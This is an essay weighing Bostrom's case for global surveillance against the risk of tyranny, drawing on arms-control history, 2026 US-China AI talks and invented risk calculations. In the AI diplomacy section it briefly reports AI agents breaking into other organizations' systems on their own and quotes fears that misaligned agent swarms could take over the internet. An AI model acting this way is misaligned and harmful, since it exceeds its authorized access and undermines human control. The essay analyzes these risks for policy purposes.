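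**Atomic energy.** In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate to a new United Nations commission, told its members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every part of the atomic industry that could contribute to a bomb, starting with the uranium mines. It would punish violators, and no state could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system was working.

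Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, before any system of control existed. The American plan would have sent inspectors around the Soviet Union while only the Americans had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check for the bomb Stalin was already building. The commission endorsed the American approach that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. Most of the scientists who had built the bomb favoured proposals of this kind, according to a note in Bostrom's paper, but by then they had little say.

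A lack of time did not cause this failure, and more warning would probably not have changed the outcome. The two governments had made their positions clear within a week, when the first Soviet test was still more than three years away.

**Nuclear safeguards.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a vague promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today.

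But the agency could inspect only what states declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly on a site that inspectors visited regularly, and they learned of the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the agency's members agreed on stronger inspection rules, which each state may accept or refuse. The agency still relies on states to act on the violations it reports. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025, the day after the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States later joined in.

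The great powers agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention quickly because they thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and his advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union signed and then greatly expanded its secret programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. An accidental release of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people in 1979, and the government blamed bad meat until after the Cold War. Negotiators did not produce a draft on inspections until 2001, and the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories.

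**The ozone layer.** In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. States had agreed on little beyond research when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. They signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the hole. The protocol at first required them only to halve CFC production, but within five years its members had agreed that rich countries would stop almost all of it by 1996. Every state eventually joined, and the world has phased out nearly 99 per cent of the controlled substances.

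The protocol is the closest of these treaties to an authority that can compel a state. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out expensive. A two-thirds majority can also tighten existing limits for all members, including those who voted against, though members have always decided by consensus. Cheating can also be detected. In 2018 scientists measuring the air found that someone was making a banned CFC. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

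These advantages were specific to CFCs. About two dozen companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. No government needed CFCs to defend itself. In Bostrom's scheme, CFCs were an unusually easy Type-2b danger to address, yet the agreement still took 13 years. It suggests that states can cooperate well on shared pollution, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would disarm.

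### Why the great powers put themselves first

Nathan Sears's 2023 doctoral thesis finds that great powers usually see threats to all humanity as matters of national security. Fear that a rival will get ahead then gives them a reason to build more of the dangerous technology instead of cooperating against the shared danger.

The atomic talks fit this explanation very well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits less well because it both protected the great powers' national interests and made everybody safer. Perhaps the explanation should be only that great powers rarely accept limits on a weapon they think they need. Even this narrower explanation is a problem for Bostrom, since it covers the cases where he most wants global governance.

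*Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) gives two reasons why states did not replace this system after they recognized the danger of nuclear war. States rely on deterrence, assuming that they will survive and tacitly accepting some risk that nobody will. They also want what international relations scholars call "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are. A country that has thought of itself as a nuclear power for decades would lose part of its identity by disarming, even if that made it safer.

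The deterrence explanation has more support. Lewis-Jones cites war games about a conflict over Taiwan in which 3 of 15 rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange, with hundreds of millions of casualties, so governments know that deterrence could fail. It is harder to show that identity matters independently, because a state that kept its weapons out of fear would behave the same way as one that kept them out of pride. Either explanation could account for South Africa dismantling its six bombs around 1990, when its leaders were ending apartheid and the Soviet threat was receding.

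Lewis-Jones does not think the balance of power has to change first. The same theory suggests a way forward, because liberal states also think of themselves as decent, and threatening to kill millions of civilians contradicts that. The paper recommends "common security", in which rivals seek safety together instead of against one another, starting with better relations between the great powers. It also accepts that states will adopt this only if they see it as serving their own national security. That condition is realistic, but it leaves the decision to the governments whose view of their own interests caused the problem.

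### What governments had agreed about AI by late 2026

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the technology's risks, does not specifically address the possibility of human extinction. Governments also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

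Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate, combining the right to life with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. Their argument might help a campaigner or persuade a domestic court. But lawyers still dispute what the principle requires, and no international court could make the United States or China stop a training run.

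The Security Council is the most powerful United Nations body and can pass resolutions that bind every state. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed it on the dangers of AI. The Council could in theory order a halt to dangerous development anywhere, but the United States and China can each veto this. The same problem affects the World Internet Conference's proposal to put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance.

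Six days after the briefing, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law, and it does not cover foreign developers.

The talks between the United States and China matter more, because any limit would have to bind those two states. After a summit in Washington in September, both governments published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The two governments set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views" on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November.

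A channel for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents could prevent a war that neither wanted. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche gives the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by themselves, as OpenAI's agents had got into other organizations' systems. Neither government would have an obvious way to assure the other that it had not ordered the attack. The channel's value depends on details that the two sides had not published. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow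 a warning. The September texts also did not define an incident.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said on television that they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be difficult because an inspector cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. Kitsch Liao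 of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make.

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, though at the same summit he had declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) described the announcement as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win, but nobody had said what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

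The rivalry continued in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, and China threatened to retaliate. Bessent, who was also announcing the cooperation, called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This is the kind of national-security reasoning that Sears described. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

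These steps are weak but still worth taking seriously. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a treaty banning most nuclear tests followed within two months. But they did not limit their missiles until 1972, and then they only froze the numbers of launchers at high levels. If AI diplomacy moved at the same speed, the first binding limits on the two leading countries would come in about 2035. Amodei fears that a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

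### What a disaster would change

Optimists can reply that governments act quickly once they are frightened. Bostrom partly agrees, since he expects strong public support for drastic policing after a few cities have been destroyed. The two great shocks of this century show how fast governments can act and how long their measures last.

Congress authorized the use of military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in an authorization that was still in force more than twenty years later. The Security Council also acted quickly, ordering every state on 28 September to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and tighten its borders. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of private groups, an aim very close to Bostrom's Type-1 concern.

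These resolutions are the best evidence against his pessimism, because the first took 17 days and both bind all states. They passed because every permanent member of the Council feared terrorists and neither resolution limited the members' own weapons. Enforcement was much weaker, because states write their own laws and report on them to a committee that has no inspectors with a right of entry and cannot penalize states that comply poorly.

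Fear did not revive the talks on biological inspections either. The anthrax letters began to arrive about two months after the United States rejected the draft. That December, with the case unsolved, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

Governments moved even faster against Covid. By early April 2020, less than a month after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, they had asked or ordered about half of humanity to stay at home. Hardly anybody would have predicted such obedience a year earlier. But each government acted mainly for its own people, and by late April about eighty countries and customs territories had restricted exports of medical supplies such as masks and ventilators.

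The international response took far longer. A group of leaders called for a pandemic treaty in March 2021, and the World Health Organization's members adopted one in May 2025, after the United States had announced that it was leaving the organization. Although the pandemic had killed many millions of people, governments were still unwilling to let an international body give them orders, and the treaty explicitly denies the organization any power to order lockdowns or vaccination. The treaty also left the hardest question, how countries would share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, for a later annex, and no state could sign it until members had agreed on that annex.

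Covid killed well under 1 per cent of humanity, and a disaster a hundred times worse might produce a hundred times the will to act. But a disaster on that scale would already meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, so the will would come too late to prevent the first one. A warning helps only if it is frightening and survivable. In the "easy nukes" scenario, the first ruined city would be such a warning, whereas an engineered pathogen that killed billions after a single release would give none.

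The cause of a disaster also has to be clear. In November 2026 a series of failures in the United States stopped flights and disrupted Microsoft's email, JPMorgan Chase's banking services and the National Security Agency's internal network. Officials blamed faulty updates and technical errors. Senator Mark Warner said AI appeared to be playing a role, by finding so many software flaws that organizations had to patch their systems all at once. The Los Angeles Times article *'It's not fine'* (2026) quoted experts who could not rule out a common cause. Trump told reporters "It's fine", though he later replaced the White House cyber director. An AI disaster may well look like this at first, and a government that does not want to regulate can choose the harmless explanation.

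Small incidents may not serve as a warning either. The number of recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, according to an analysis cited by the World Internet Conference, but no binding limit on AI's capabilities followed. The analysis used data from the OECD's monitor, which relies on news reports, so part of the rise may reflect greater interest in AI.

How long emergency measures last seems to depend on how many people notice them. Lockdowns disrupted nearly everyone's daily life, and most governments had dropped them within about two years. China kept its lockdowns until December 2022 and ended them shortly after street protests. The counterterrorism measures of 2001 lasted far longer because most people noticed them only at the airport. Universal surveillance would probably resemble the counterterrorism measures once people got used to the devices.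 A frightened public might therefore accept it quickly and be slow to end it, which would serve Bostrom's purpose but is also what his critics fear most.

A system can take a long time to build even with strong support. After the 2001 attacks, the US Congress passed a law in 2005 that required more secure identity cards for domestic flights. US states objected to the cost and the loss of privacy, and airports began to enforce the rule only in May 2025. That law involved only one national government, and a global network of worn cameras would be much harder to introduce.

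The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 is a more hopeful precedent for the AI incident channel. Soviet officials said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, states adopted a convention that requires a government to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. States did not adopt a binding treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on governments reviewing one another's reports.

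After a disaster, states can agree within months to share information. They can also agree within weeks to act against a common enemy, if a body with the authority already exists. The Security Council needed only 17 days in 2001 because governments had spent years creating it in the 1940s, during a war that killed more than 60 million people. The great powers had joined only on condition that it could never act against them.

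## Weighing the risk of devastation against the risk of tyranny

Adopting Bostrom's remedy would mean accepting a greater risk of tyranny in exchange for a smaller risk of devastation. Bostrom says the exchange might be worth making but doesn't say how much extra risk of tyranny would be too much. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the following example uses invented ones to show which assumptions determine whether the exchange is worth making.

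### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a surveillance system cuts the yearly risk of devastation from 1 to 0.1 per cent and raises the yearly risk of permanent tyranny from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. Over 50 years, if each risk is calculated separately, the chance of devastation falls from 39 to 5 per cent and the chance of tyranny rises from 5 to 22 per cent. The system cuts the risk of devastation by about 35 percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by 17, so it is worth having only if permanent tyranny is less than about twice as bad as devastation. Counting only whichever disaster comes first lowers this limit slightly, to 1.9 times.

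Other assumptions matter much more.

| Change to the example | Fall in the chance of devastation | Rise in the chance of permanent tyranny | The system is worth it if tyranny is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 points | 17 points | 2.0 times as bad |
| Partial measures have already halved the yearly risk of devastation | 17 points | 17 points | 1.0 times as bad |
| The system removes only a third of the risk of devastation | 11 points | 17 points | 0.6 times as bad |
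| The danger ends after 20 years but the system stays | 16 points | 17 points | 0.9 times as bad |
| The danger ends after 20 years and so does the system | 16 points | 7 points | 2.2 times as bad |
| One devastation in four would itself lead to permanent tyranny | 35 points | 9 points | 4.0 times as bad |

The original example overstates the benefit of surveillance. On Bostrom's even spread, police who stopped nine attackers in ten would remove at most a third of the risk, as in the third row. DNA screening combined with better defences might remove between a quarter and a half of it without any general surveillance, which makes the second row achievable. The last row supports Bostrom's case most, because frightened survivors of a catastrophe might well accept a dictator.

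The example also assumes that surveillance of citizens could prevent any kind of devastation. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how scholars study existential risk, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that armed forces, powerful states and very large technology companies are the most likely to create the hazards and often control the surveillance as well. If half of the yearly risk came from governments, the system could cut the total only from 1 to 0.55 per cent, and the limit would fall from 2.0 to 0.9.

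### How bad each disaster would be

Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity. A worldwide tyranny would do about as much harm to the people alive at the time if it destroyed 15 per cent of the value of everybody's life, and twice as much at 30 per cent. This comparison ignores the suffering of those who survive the devastation. But a permanent tyranny would also harm every later generation. If it destroyed 15 per cent of the value of life in each generation, it would be twice as bad as the devastation after two generations, assuming civilization would have recovered from the devastation.

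Civilization might well recover from devastation. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in a few years, and the population returned to its former size within about two centuries. A modern economy might be harder to rebuild than a farming society. More seriously, recovery would not remove the "black ball", the technology that caused the devastation, so a single recoverable disaster could become a series. Bostrom counted recurring collapse as an existential catastrophe in an earlier paper.

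People who care mainly about the distant future usually rate permanent tyranny as far worse than a disaster from which people recover. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) puts "unrecoverable dystopia" in the same class as extinction and unrecoverable collapse. Suppose civilization never recovered from one devastation in ten, and permanent tyranny destroyed half the value of the future. Tyranny would then be five times as bad as devastation, and the system in the example would do more harm than good. If tyranny destroyed only a tenth of the value of the future, the two would be equally bad, and the system would be worth having.

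*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, contains the closest published calculation. In its example, new bioweapons would let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but by reducing diversity and locking in more authoritarian control, it would make civilization 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

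If a free future has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it. Forethought divides this difference into a gain of 0.01 from preventing extinction and a loss of 0.05 from making the surviving civilization worse. The government would be the better choice only if it removed an extinction risk greater than 5 per cent.

Forethought uses the example against Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule favours the world government because a 5 per cent loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. The example is a fair objection to the rule, but it is weak evidence about actual world governments because Forethought stipulates the loss. A government that ended wars and helped the poor might make the future better. The loss in the example is also certain, whereas people usually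 fear a small chance of something much worse.

Tyranny might be even worse than extinction. Forethought argues that there is no natural limit to how bad a future could be, because a world full of extreme suffering would get worse if it grew. Someone who takes this possibility seriously could reject the system in the example however many lives it saved. But most tyrannies have not been like this, and most people living under them have wanted to go on living.

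### Whether a tyranny would last for ever

A world regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year would last a hundred years on average. That would be terrible but recoverable, as devastation may be. If only one in four of the tyrannies in the example proved permanent, the chance of permanent tyranny would rise by about 4 percentage points instead of 17, and the limit would go from 2 to 8. This leaves aside the harm done by the tyrannies that ended.

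Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, would make extremely long-lasting institutions technically feasible. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill published by Forethought, develops the argument and compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. Societies have always changed, partly because rulers die and cannot fully control what their successors want. An AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and the regime could check later versions of the AGI against a stored copy of the original. New inventions and foreign rivals also upset regimes, but a regime that ruled the whole world and had already discovered nearly everything would face neither.

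Robin Hanson, who doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive, is also sceptical of this risk. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* he says that MacAskill's argument requires a power that keeps its values stable, takes over and imposes its will everywhere forever. He thinks the only scenario that comes close is a single AI improving itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else, which he considers unlikely. Even that power, he adds, would have to compete with alien civilizations in roughly a billion years.

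Hanson's remark about aliens makes little practical difference, since a tyranny of a thousand years would cover about forty generations. His doubt about how anyone would take over the world matters more for AI than for Bostrom's remedy, because a world government with ubiquitous surveillance would already have that power. Nobody has shown that such a government could keep its values fixed, and the AGI that the argument requires does not yet exist.

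The same Forethought essay also questions whether human extinction would end civilization permanently. Its guess is that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, aliens might still settle this part of the cosmos. Preventing extinction might then be worth, for example, 75 per cent less to the long-run future than it seems. A permanent world regime would prevent any such replacement, so this makes tyranny look worse by comparison. But there is no evidence about how often civilizations arise, and the argument does not reduce the harm to the people who die.

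### Rights that may not be open to trade

The arithmetic so far assumes that a large enough gain can justify any loss, which many philosophers reject. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever good would follow. He declined to say whether those limits still hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror", the situation at issue here.

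Courts have had to decide how far a state may go to protect people. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. It held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects to save others. Privacy has weaker protection under the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids torture without exception but allows governments to interfere with private life where this is "necessary in a democratic society". In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the bulk interception of communications in principle but ruled that Britain's safeguards had been inadequate.

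Somebody who accepted these distinctions might agree to wear a camera if nothing else could prevent mass murder, but still refuse to imprison a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, even if that saved more lives. If a measure has to be "necessary", the government would also have to show that milder ones, such as DNA screening and clean air, were not enough.

Adding up people's satisfaction can also miss what is wrong with a tyranny. The Forethought essay points out that a future dictator might be able to design citizens who sincerely supported him, so he would not need to watch them. Such a regime could score very well on satisfaction alone. Anyone who still finds it abhorrent must think that people's freedom to reject their rulers has some value of its own.

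### Whose consent counts

The invented numbers give a rough idea of the strength of Bostrom's complaint against a state that refuses surveillance. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's population refused while every other country took part, and plotters did not move there, its refusal would add 0.009 percentage points to the world's yearly risk of devastation. Over 50 years that is about a 0.4 per cent chance of a disaster that kills at least 1.2 billion people, or some five million expected deaths, nearly all of them abroad.

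Those neighbours have a serious grievance, but invading the country would be a mistake unless the chance of the invasion causing a devastating war was below 0.4 per cent. If the country had nuclear weapons, the chance would probably be higher than that. The country might also protect its neighbours from tyranny by serving as a refuge and an example. Assuming tyranny and devastation are equally bad, the country would offset the danger it caused if its example cut the world's yearly risk of permanent tyranny from 0.5 to 0.49 per cent. Caplan thinks that the existence of independent countries matters far more than that.

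This defence of the refusing country depends on plotters staying in their own countries. If they could easily move there and release a pathogen, one unwatched country could undo most of what the others had achieved. Strictly checking who enters the country and what laboratory equipment it buys might be a better compromise than making it watch its citizens.

A world government would also impose a risk on people who had voted against it, and on their descendants. Cremer and Kemp say that people with different moral views should deliberate before anyone assumes that the risk of an authoritarian state taking over Bostrom's system is acceptable. They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to examine such policies before the wider public approves them. They argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes than small elites and would block extreme measures.

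That seems right about calm times, but it is less reassuring after an attack, when a majority might vote for measures that fell mainly on a minority. Assemblies would therefore do the most good if they met before any disaster and decided what the government could never do in an emergency. They could not settle the dispute with a country that refused, because its own assembly might have voted to refuse.

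### Acting on unknown probabilities

The least well-supported number in the example is the 0.4-point increase in the yearly risk of tyranny. If the true increase were a tenth of that, the system would be worth having unless tyranny were more than 18 times as bad as devastation. If it were ten times larger, that threshold would fall to 0.4 times. Published guesses are too imprecise to distinguish these cases. The guesses from Caplan and 80,000 Hours differ by at least a factor of five, and neither source estimates how much surveillance would add to the risk.

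Cremer and Kemp think expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, is unsuited to existential risk. They say that numbers can make personal intuitions look objective. Very large stakes can also outweigh any doubt about the probabilities. They quote Bostrom's argument that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of an astronomical number of future lives, an almost unimaginably small cut in the risk of extinction is worth far more than a billion lives today. Such a calculation could justify nearly any surveillance system.

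It could equally rule one out, since a permanent tyranny would spoil the same astronomical future. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is also less open to this criticism than Bostrom's earlier work, because devastation as he defines it would be bad enough to matter even without counting future generations.

Cremer and Kemp also warn of "response risk", the danger that a remedy does more harm than the original threat. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This may be partly because governments probably use such powers when a disaster is already going badly, but the finding is still some reason to doubt that drastic powers save lives.

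Hanson notes on Overcoming Bias that it may be very hard to weigh the extreme but unlikely scenarios that favour more government against those that favour less. A common rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, does not help here, because devastation and permanent tyranny are both possible whether or not anyone builds a global surveillance system. A government that refuses to weigh these risks and builds nothing is still betting that the danger is small.

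The risk estimates are better used to find measures that would be worthwhile under most of them. Clean air and DNA screening lower the risk of devastation while adding almost nothing to the risk of tyranny, so they are worthwhile whether the risk of devastation is 1 per cent a year or 0.01 per cent. A network of worn cameras is worthwhile only if the danger is large, the cameras work, and the tyranny they might support is unlikely or short.

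### Keeping options open

When people expect to know more later, it is worth giving something up to avoid decisions they cannot reverse. This is called option value, and both sides can appeal to it. Extinction would remove every later choice, and so might a permanent world regime. Bostrom's standby system would preserve the option of stopping an attack at short notice, but later rulers could misuse it.

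The table shows how much reversibility can be worth. If the danger ends after 20 years and the system stays, the system is worth having only if tyranny is at least slightly less bad than devastation. If the system ends with the danger, it is worth having even if tyranny is up to 2.2 times as bad as devastation. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and global institutions lapse unless governments renew them, perhaps every 20 years. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every constitution should expire after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation".

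The Forethought essay's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. States might likewise accept ten years of inspections of AI laboratories even if they would never accept permanent ones. But Intelsat had no power over anyone's freedom, so nobody had much reason to try to keep the interim terms in place.

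Ord has proposed that humanity first reduce existential risks to a low level and then take its time deciding what future it wants, a stage he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot put off all decisions about values until humanity is safe. Some would give up technological progress for safety, while others regard losing that progress as the disaster to avoid. The objection is a good one and also applies to surveillance, because choosing how much of it to accept on the way to safety already means choosing between security and freedom. Option value can still rule out some choices, since almost everyone, whatever future they prefer, would reject a surveillance system that no later generation could switch off.

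An expiry date in a law may not be enough to end surveillance, since a government can renew the law or ignore it. Engineers could also design surveillance devices to stop working unless international bodies kept renewing their approval, as Buterin proposed for AI chips. A government determined to keep watching could build new devices without this limit, but that would take time, and people would see it happening.
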